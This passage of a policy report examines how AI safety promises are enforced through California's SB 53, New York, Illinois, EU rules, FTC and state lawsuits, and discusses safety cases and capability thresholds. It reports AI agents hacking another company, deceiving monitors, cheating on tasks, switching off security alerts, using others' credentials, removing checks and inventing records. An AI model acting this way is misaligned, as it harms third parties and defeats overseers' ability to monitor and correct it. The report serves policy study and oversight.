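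The act excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, but it makes no such exception for breaking the framework. A developer that switches off a filter by accident has still failed to comply, though the fine depends on how severe the violation is.

Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors for 11 months from May 2025, and SB 53 was in force for the last few of those months. Whether the lapse broke the law depends partly on which document counts as the framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53, and it treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. But the statute defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition fairly well, so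 the attorney general could argue that both documents bind the company. If a court disagreed, developers could make only cautious promises in their compliance frameworks and publish more impressive ones elsewhere without being legally bound by them.

OpenAI's pledge of compute would probably fall outside the duty to comply, because research budgets are not among the ten matters. But the act forbids false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI falsely claimed today that a fifth of a particular stock of chips was going to safety research, the attorney general might have a case and could demand the records to prove it.

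The public gets much less evidence than the state does. Incident reports and the summaries of internal risks that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public records law. The office's first annual report on incidents, due on January 1, 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions where they can. They must also keep the full text for five years, so a later investigator can still find out what a company knew.

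California's SB 53 handles the withdrawal of promises better than most voluntary policies do, but a company can still loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Anthropic's first policy was stricter because it required the company to publish changes before they took effect. At least for material changes, SB 53 does forbid the kind of undisclosed changes Zhu found when comparing versions of companies' frameworks.

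The $1 million fine is small, equal to about 18 hours of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large and about ten minutes for one with a hundred times the revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones.

### The first year of SB 53

The law's first public test came within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI was treating the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group said that the framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was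 ambiguous. No enforcement action over the allegation has become public.

The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a different weakness. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, theft of a model's weights and loss of control, count only if somebody dies or is hurt. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack injured nobody. Unless it fitted the fourth category, OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report that its agents had broken into another company.

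Legislators narrowed the definition on purpose. According to a California State Assembly analysis, their changes to the bill included limiting some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, adding the good-faith exemption and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million. In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to add some protection back. It wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed California's earlier frontier AI bill in 2024. Its 2026 request is fairly strong evidence that the 2025 definition missed something, since companies rarely ask for duties they could already have been accused of breaching.

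### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's SB 53 and repeats a sentence of its findings almost word for word. Illinois took the same model and added a compulsory audit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a way to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

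| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who sees the framework | The public | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary if reducing risk requires it |
| Changes | New text and reasons within 30 days | Californian model | Californian model | Changelog with reasons, to the AI Office within five working days |
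| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

As of December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force. New York's law was originally much tougher, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The state then cut these penalties by 90%. It also began defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

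New York kept a regulator that can add to the rules, which California lacks. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final law of March 2026 creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that large developers will fund the office in proportion to their size and file disclosure statements with the state every two years, and that the office may require further reports or publications. A regulator funded by its industry can become too friendly with it, but compulsory fees are safer than voluntary ones because a company can't cancel them after a critical finding.

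California, New York and Illinois all considered compulsory audits, but only Illinois kept them. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, a date the State Assembly chose to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. New York's bill also required outside auditors when it was introduced. In Illinois, an independent party must audit a large developer's compliance every year and assess its internal controls, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first counts as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. A summary of the law by the software distributor Carahsoft adds that the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days.

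The law firm Cooley calls this a move from disclosure to verification in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). That description is accurate, but an audit of compliance with a company's own framework would presumably rank low on the scale of assurance levels unless the company gave the auditor much more access to its records. Illinois companies will also have a period in which little of the law applies. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, but under the interpretation in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to have a framework begins only in 2028, together with the audits.

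California has since started to regulate the auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws that Newsom signed in September 2026. One sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence. The laws do more to address the shortage of qualified auditors than the lack of incentives to hire them.

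The EU code requires more than any of the state laws but makes less of it public. A signatory gives the AI Office its full framework, and a report on each of its riskiest models by the time that model goes on sale. It has to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also bring in outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined 3% of that, or $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

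But a company can decline to sign, as Meta did, and show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Most of the evidence also goes to one office in Brussels, so outsiders have to trust that office to read it. In California, by contrast, anybody can compare a company's published framework with what the company does.

### When a broken pledge is deception

The three state laws all date from 2025 or later, but older laws already forbid companies to mislead their customers. In the United States the main one is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Under a policy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has followed since 1983, it has to show three things to prove deception:

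- The company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
- It would mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- It was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product.

The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. For decades it has used this law against broken promises, mostly about privacy. In 2011 it charged Facebook with telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. The case ended in an order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A first case usually produces a binding order rather than a fine, and the large penalties come if the company breaks the order. So deception law also turns promises into duties, though more slowly than SB 53.

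OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge would be a hard case, mainly because of materiality. The commission could get the figures that OpenAI never published, and they might well show that the team received far less than most readers expected. The commission also presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material. But OpenAI could reply that nobody bought a ChatGPT subscription because of the chips a research team would get by 2027. The announcement was aimed at job-seeking engineers. A claim that filters screen every exchange would be much easier to prosecute, because it describes the product and is either true or false on the day the company makes it.

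Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause would be even harder to challenge under deception law, which punishes companies for saying one thing while doing another but doesn't stop them from withdrawing a promise. A company that meant its promise when it made it, kept it for a while and then dropped it publicly has probably not deceived anybody.

A senior official confirmed on September 30, 2026, the day after the White House accord, that the commission is investigating AI developers. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. It had been under way for months by then, according to press reports cited in Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The commission has not said whether it has found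 any violation. In mid-October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which relays reporting by Axios. An investigator would want both kinds of material to compare what a company did with what it told customers, though the requests don't show which statements the commission doubts.

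The states have moved faster. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that on October 14 eight of them, including Arizona and West Virginia, each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without disclosing the risks, and they want penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. Materiality should be less of an obstacle in these cases, because parents care whether a chatbot is safe for their children. OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that it had added protections for different ages.

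### California's case against OpenAI

California itself brought the case closest to frontier safety. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on November 16, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes as the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks.

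Bonta did not bring a claim under SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and includes an allegation that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models. The other is for public nuisance, which means harm to a whole community. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive on the grounds that it was training models that ignored instructions, cheated on tasks and tried to deceive monitors.

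According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, though the state has not shown that each loss of control was an attack on somebody. NPR adds that OpenAI had earlier admitted not monitoring its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. The investigation therefore obtained a figure that four months of voluntary disclosure had not produced, but Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

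OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is true, and Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked into systems they shouldn't have. But that point is a better answer to the nuisance charge than to the deception charge, which concerns OpenAI's own statements. No court has ruled on either charge.

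The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every misled customer instead, the total could be far larger. The state's request for a court order probably matters more, because the order would impose a safety duty that OpenAI could not amend. It would require OpenAI to develop and test its models safely, and a judge could specify what that involves and punish the company for disobeying.

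### Do penalties reward vague promises?

A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less, or more vaguely. This is a serious objection to SB 53 because the law relies on companies' own wording. If SB 53 had been in force and had covered Anthropic's first policy, the company might have violated the law by finishing a round of tests three days late. A rival that had promised to test "at appropriate intervals" could have taken three months longer without breaking its promise.

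The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports the same conclusion. OpenAI defended itself by saying that its framework was ambiguous. Company lawyers will have noticed that this defence was usable, and they may object the next time a safety team wants to add a specific number to a framework.

Still, the effect seems modest so far. Companies wrote vaguely long before anyone could fine them for breaking their commitments, as the White House commitments of 2023 and their own frameworks show. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing looks suspicious, but Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year, and the company gave reasons that had nothing to do with fines. The fine itself isn't much of a threat either. A developer that broke 20 precise promises in a year would owe at most $20 million, and an attorney general is unlikely to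 sue over a three-day delay. The developer would probably worry more about bad publicity and the cost of handing over documents.

A fine on the European scale would make companies take their promises more seriously, but it would also give them a much stronger reason to remove the substance from those promises. Raising the penalty without addressing the wording could therefore make matters worse.

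The usual reply is that a law can set minimum content, so that a company can't avoid obligations by saying nothing. SB 53 does this only loosely. It lists ten matters and requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of them, so a developer could cover all ten with statements qualified by "where appropriate". The EU code requires a measurable risk level that has not yet been reached, which commits the company to something about its next model. New York's new office could set a similar requirement by regulation.

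A workable minimum legal duty would specify what a safety framework must contain and let the company choose the figures. Every framework would have to include at least one capability threshold for each main danger, the test for detecting it, the longest interval between tests, and what the company will do if a model crosses the threshold. Seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 already had these elements in some form, so a legislature would not have to guess what to require, as it would have in 2023. Companies would be tempted to choose figures that are easy to meet, but journalists, customers and rivals could compare a three-month testing interval with a twelve-month one, which they can't do when companies promise only "appropriate" testing.

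This would not settle whether a threshold is in the right place. Someone with expertise and the power to reject a framework would have to judge that, and none of the three states has given an official that job. Audits don't solve this problem either. The Illinois auditor can find that a company broke its framework, but if the framework commits the company to almost nothing, the auditor would have to find that it complied. Such an auditor might be most useful for reporting that a promise was too vague to check.

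Courts could help by reading an unclear promise against the company that wrote it, as they often do with contracts that one side drafted. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which gives the attorney general an argument for this approach, but that rule applies to the statute and not to a company's own text. Companies can less easily escape deception law by being vague, because it depends on what a reasonable reader would have understood. But a claim such as "we take safety seriously" is usually too vague to mislead anyone.

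### Congress, the administration and the states

Congress has passed no equivalent of these laws. According to Reuters, some members have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from November 2026, Amodei asked for broader legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build its successor. It would also allow the government to block dangerous training. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with the power to shut systems down.

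The Trump administration has preferred to leave safety to the companies and to discourage state regulation. An executive order of December 11, 2025, is meant to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding, IAPP reports. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it "outrageous" to block the states while taking no federal action, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override one, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Newsom has asked for national rules.

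The case against legal duties is stronger than its association with industry lobbying suggests. Part of it is that lawmakers can't easily tell which models are dangerous. SB 53 uses a threshold based on computing operations because they are easy to count. Better training methods could produce a dangerous model below the threshold, and a harmless model could exceed it. The state's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in under three years. Some of those changes weakened the policy, but others corrected real mistakes, and no legislature revises laws that quickly.

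Opponents also argue that existing law is enough. Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, have long said that laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection already cover most of what AI companies might do wrong. Bonta's suit is their best evidence. When a frontier developer's agents attacked another company, the state had a frontier AI law but sued under two older laws. However, the older laws applied only after the attack. A duty to monitor agents during testing, of the kind OpenAI now supports, would have applied in June.

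Separate state laws can also conflict. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident will soon have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws substantially harmonised and, in practice, a national standard, while the analysis of New York's final text describes it as another unique state standard. A company can comply with all three reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. Conflicts over what a safe model must do would be harder to resolve, but the states have avoided them so far by requiring so little.

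The objection that gets the most attention is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and he used the same term for Amodei's plan of November 2026. The simplest version of the argument is about fixed costs. If frameworks, audits and lawyers cost $10 million a year, an invented figure, that is 2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. The larger company can afford an expense that may be too much for its next challenger.

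The state laws partly address this objection by exempting companies below the revenue threshold from most duties, so a challenger takes on those duties only once it is already large. The lobbying record also doesn't fit the idea that big companies wanted regulation to keep rivals out. Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill in 2024 after the technology industry objected, and the second lost its audits and nine tenths of its maximum fine before it became law. Big companies that wanted an expensive barrier would have fought to keep the audits and the larger fine.

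A less obvious kind of capture is harder to dismiss. SB 53 makes a company's own framework the legal standard, and the legislature noted in its findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice. A law that requires the leading companies to do roughly what they already do adds little to their burden and lets them tell customers that the state supervises them. Critics who fear this should want a more demanding law, with content that companies don't write for themselves. Sacks and the administration want less law, which would leave companies' promises as they wrote them.

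### The case for a ban

Some people consider this dispute irrelevant. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody knows how to build an AI far beyond human ability without losing control of it, and that governments should ban the attempt by international agreement. In their view, a company that follows its framework perfectly, reports every incident on time and welcomes its auditors could still destroy humanity. Fines of $1 million per violation or 3% of turnover look absurdly small beside that outcome. They might add that accountable promises are harmful if they persuade the public that someone has the danger under control.

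If they are right about the danger, the conclusion is hard to avoid, because evidence that a company kept its promises would not show that the promises were sufficient. But the argument depends on a claim about technology that many researchers reject or hold with much less confidence. People who put the chance of disaster at 5% have more reason to care how well companies manage the risk.

Even a ban would require accountability, because it would in effect be a promise by governments and companies not to train systems beyond some limit. Someone would have to define that limit, as SB 53 does with its threshold of 10^26 operations, and detect secret training runs. Someone would also have to decide who could raise the limit and on what evidence, and hold particular people responsible for a breach. A country that suspected its rivals of cheating would have the same reasons to break the ban that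 Anthropic gave for no longer promising to pause.

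## What counts as evidence that a promise was kept

California's fines and the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want both depend on establishing what a company did, and people disagree about how much proof that takes. Supporters of candid reporting would accept a company's own account if it includes the embarrassing parts. Supporters of audits want an outsider to see the records behind the account. A government that had agreed to a ban with a rival country would want records that the rival could not fake.

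### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence is stronger the less it relies on the company's word.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What outsiders still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Anthropic's statement that it has delayed a training run by six weeks | Everything |
| The company's own test results | Anthropic's figure for the share of its compute that goes to safety | That the company measured the right thing and reported it honestly |
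| Results that others can reproduce | Scores of released models on public tests | That the company has no very different model in private |
| Inspection with inside access | METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving | That the company showed METR everything relevant |
| Technical records that are hard to forge | Signed logs from AI chips, which are still mostly a proposal | That the chips are genuine and the list of them is complete |

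According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20 went to safety work. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, since OpenAI never gave a similar figure for its 20% pledge. But Anthropic chose the week and decided which jobs counted as safety. It also reported that its monitors had blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its AI agents. An outsider can't tell whether that rate is low because the agents behave well or because the monitors miss decisions they should block.

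Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public test on it. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many such tests into one score, its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. According to an unofficial online summary titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's own version of the index relies mostly on internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

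Results that others can reproduce are also limited, because they cover only what the company has released. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

METR had inside access for the 11-week investigation behind its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Employees who used the best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports. Both numbers could be right, since researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make progress twice as fast, but the employees' word alone would have given a very different impression of the pace of progress.

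Readers of METR's assessment have to trust METR, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the assessment harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR, which saw the redacted material, writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain.

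### A safety case and how to attack it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The argument explains why the evidence supports that conclusion, which a collection of evidence alone doesn't do. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988 killed 167 people, and nuclear operators use them too.

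AI developers have started to borrow the method. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced tests fixed in advance with an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from a threshold. The current version recommends that every developer past a threshold make "a strong argument" that it has contained the danger. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

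OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had switched off security alerts. A user had told it not to send Slack messages, and it interpreted this as including the alerts. Suppose a company wants to show that it will notice any similar incident. The numbers in this hypothetical example are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the next six months, no agent inside the company will switch off security alerts for more than a day without a person finding out. |
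| Argument | Agents almost never try. A monitor catches nearly every attempt, and a daily check of the settings catches the rest. |
| Evidence | Agents made no attempts in 3,000 test tasks. The monitor caught 198 of 200 attempts that staff staged. The daily check has run every day for a year. |
| Assumptions | The test tasks resemble real work, and the staged attempts resemble real ones. Every agent runs under the monitor. An agent that can switch off the alerts can't also switch off the daily check. |

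If something hasn't happened in 3,000 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If the agents carry out a million tasks in six months, there could be as many as 1,000 attempts, and a monitor that misses one in 100 would miss ten of them. The claim therefore depends on the daily check, for which the evidence is weakest, because the company knows that the check runs but has never tested it on alerts that an agent switched off.

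The assumptions can be challenged just as easily. Anthropic's staff presumably believed that its biological filters covered everyone they were supposed to, but for 11 months the filters didn't. The reviewer should ask for a count of agents that run outside the monitor, and for a test in which an agent has permission to change both the alerts and the check.

The company could respond to these objections by running more tests or making a weaker claim, which is much of the point of writing the argument down. But the company chooses what goes into the case, and a reviewer may not notice what it has left out. Anthropic's policy raises a further problem for models that can automate research. By then, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind a safety case, so reviewers would have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

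### How well tests predict behaviour in use

Researchers worry most about the first assumption in the example, that test tasks resemble real work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make sure results are informative outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. Models can also behave differently when someone is testing or monitoring them.

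The errors can also make models look less safe than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests were useful for ranking models, but they could misstate how often a model would misbehave.

The wording of a promise affects whether tests can show that a company kept it. Suppose model A ignores warnings in 8% of tests and 3% of real cases, while model B ignores them in 12% of tests and 5% of real cases. If the company promised that its next model, A, would ignore warnings less often than B, the tests would correctly show that the company kept its promise. If it promised a rate below 5% in real use, A would meet that target, but the 8% test result would suggest that it didn't. A company that promises a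 rate should therefore measure it in real use, and an outsider would need access to those records to check it.

Evidence from real use also has gaps. OpenAI notes that monitors can miss misbehaviour, rare failures may take a long time to appear, and a safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the model would have done next. The company therefore has AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that got in their way and inventing records to replace lost ones. OpenAI intends to make these searches a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

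Some evaluations are weak because the tester had too little time. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release, but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. If OpenAI had promised an independent evaluation before release, the four-day evaluation would have kept that promise.

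Mallen thinks the tests have some value. He believes there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks to pursue some long-term goal.

### When progress counts as doubled

If-then commitments also need evidence of whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for automated AI research, which matters most in its policy because compulsory outside review and both promises to delay depend on it.

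Version 2.1 set one threshold for AI research at the ability to fully automate entry-level research and another at the ability to dramatically speed up progress. Version 3.0, in February 2026, made capability thresholds part of a set of recommendations for the whole industry. Five weeks later, version 3.1 changed how Anthropic would decide whether its models had crossed the research threshold. Anthropic called this mostly a clarification but acknowledged some changes of substance. Version 3.4, in July, changed the threshold again, and Anthropic admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

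The second way to reach the threshold is to double the pace of progress. In the policy's example, a developer normally triples its compute over a given period and also makes its methods three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold gain, which Anthropic calls an effective scaleup. If the period is a year, doubling the pace means fitting two years' gains into one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. If compute still only triples, the methods have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which would normally take three years. So AI would have to triple the pace of research on methods to double the overall pace.

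Version 3.4 clarified that a developer doesn't cross the threshold if AI merely offsets a slowdown. Suppose chips become scarce and progress would fall to half its old rate without AI, but AI keeps it at the old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, but that isn't enough. It also has to be twice the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue.

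The change makes the threshold easier to check in one respect, because Anthropic can measure its past rate but can only estimate what would have happened without AI. It also makes the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic adopted the change on July 8, and METR later found it plausible that the company's models of July 15 had crossed the threshold anyway.

Anthropic and METR disagreed over a very small margin. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the unredacted report that Anthropic's figures implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold. Nobody can measure the pace of progress closely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and the range around METR's later estimate was far wider than that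 gap.

The choice of baseline can matter more than any of this. Epoch AI found that progress on its public index had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period after that jump. Using the slower years before 2024 would have given a ratio of about 3.6 if the two indices were interchangeable, but they aren't. METR's choice fits the policy, which requires the fastest earlier rate, but only if AI was not yet contributing much by 2025, which Anthropic also has to judge.

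Zinner, who writes a newsletter with an AI system, compared three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. In the November 10 version, before its next Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. That rule is sensible because by the time test scores reveal a faster trend, the research behind it is already finished. But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement, and forecasts were among the things Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

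Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A day before the filing, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. This and the filing can both be true, because the filing concerns a trend rather than a single model. But the rules on outside review and delay apply to a model that crosses the threshold, so Anthropic may have met the threshold without having a model that those rules cover. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

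### Limiting models by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a threshold that is much easier to measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* outlines his idea that developers should agree on common limits, based partly on a number called perplexity. They would not go past a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

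Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose a passage has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8 before seeing them. Multiplying these gives 1/16. Because there are two tokens, we take the square root, which is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

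Researchers usually report the logarithm, called the loss. For these two models, the losses are about 1.39 and 0.69. On OpenAI's main test set, which is text from its own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be.

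He listed several weaknesses himself. Developers use different test sets, nobody knows the lowest possible score, and perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large amount of text. thezvi welcomed the disclosure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but added that companies divide text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens are twice as long as another's, its loss per token is twice as high even when its model predicts the whole text equally well, because the same total loss is averaged over half as many tokens. Measuring the loss per character would fix this problem.

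Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but said it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches a model to solve problems and write code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures used for four OpenAI models.

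| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which is more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by adjusting training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. His third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

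Kaplan works for a rival, but his figures are evidence of a weakness that Pachocki had already conceded. Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add tests of finished models, tests of how well they can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. He would also place outside evaluators inside companies and add a waiting period before companies use a new model to help build the next one.

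Perplexity can be measured precisely, but nobody knows what a loss of 0.70 means. Anthropic's research threshold has the opposite problem, because it describes something people have reason to fear but can hardly be measured. Combining the two would probably work better than using either alone, provided someone outside the company takes the measurements. An outside body could keep a secret collection of text and run each company's pretrained model on it, though it would still need access inside the company to confirm it was testing the right model.

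### Proving that nothing happened

Promises not to do something are the hardest to verify, and they include the most important ones, such as a promise to pause. A company can prove that it published a report by showing it, but to prove that it did not train a model, it has to account for everything its chips were doing instead.

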